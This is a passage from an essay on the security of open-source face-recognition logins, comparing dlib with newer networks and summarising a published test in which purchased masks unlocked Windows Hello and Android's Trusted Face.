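The evidence against dlib partly reflects its age, and developers can already choose better networks. InsightFace has ranked among the top performers in NIST's test. MagFace and ElasticFace were much harder to attack with master faces than an older FaceNet implementation.

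This is a strong reason to replace dlib, but the other additions would remain necessary. A more accurate network still recognises the user in a stolen photograph, and ArcFace failed under the flickering LED lamp despite its higher LFW score.

The developer still has to measure the chosen model at a strict threshold on the system's own camera, and to check its licence.

### Failures of closed products

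Fox-IT's white paper gives good evidence that commercial products also fail. An NCC Group researcher enrolled his own face in Windows Hello on a Microsoft tablet and in Trusted Face on an Android phone. He sent three selfies to a novelty mask company and bought two masks for $299 each. He unlocked both devices with a mask, although Microsoft's system used infrared light and had a stated false acceptance rate of 1 in 100,000.

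Microsoft suspected that the way Windows Hello updated its templates caused the problem. The system added new samples to the stored template to improve recognition, but its criteria for accepting them were too loose, and the template weakened over time until the mask matched. A developer who adds automatic template updates to dlib could create the same problem.

These results suggest that buying a closed product doesn't guarantee security. Open-source software has an advantage because outsiders can inspect the code and test it as much as they like. The NIST and FIDO limits are the same whether or not the source code is public.

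But the failures of commercial products don't make an untested library safer. Microsoft changed its software after the report, and the researcher could no longer get in with the same masks, although he tested only one person's face. Google's documentation had already warned that Trusted Face was less secure than a PIN, and Google deprecated the feature in Android 10. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats*, manufacturers of current Android devices need independent tests of how often their sensors accept artefacts.

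An open-source login would also need someone to run or commission the tests, publish the error rates and fix the failures. The last listed release of face_recognition was in 2020, so a developer who builds a login on it should expect to do that work alone.
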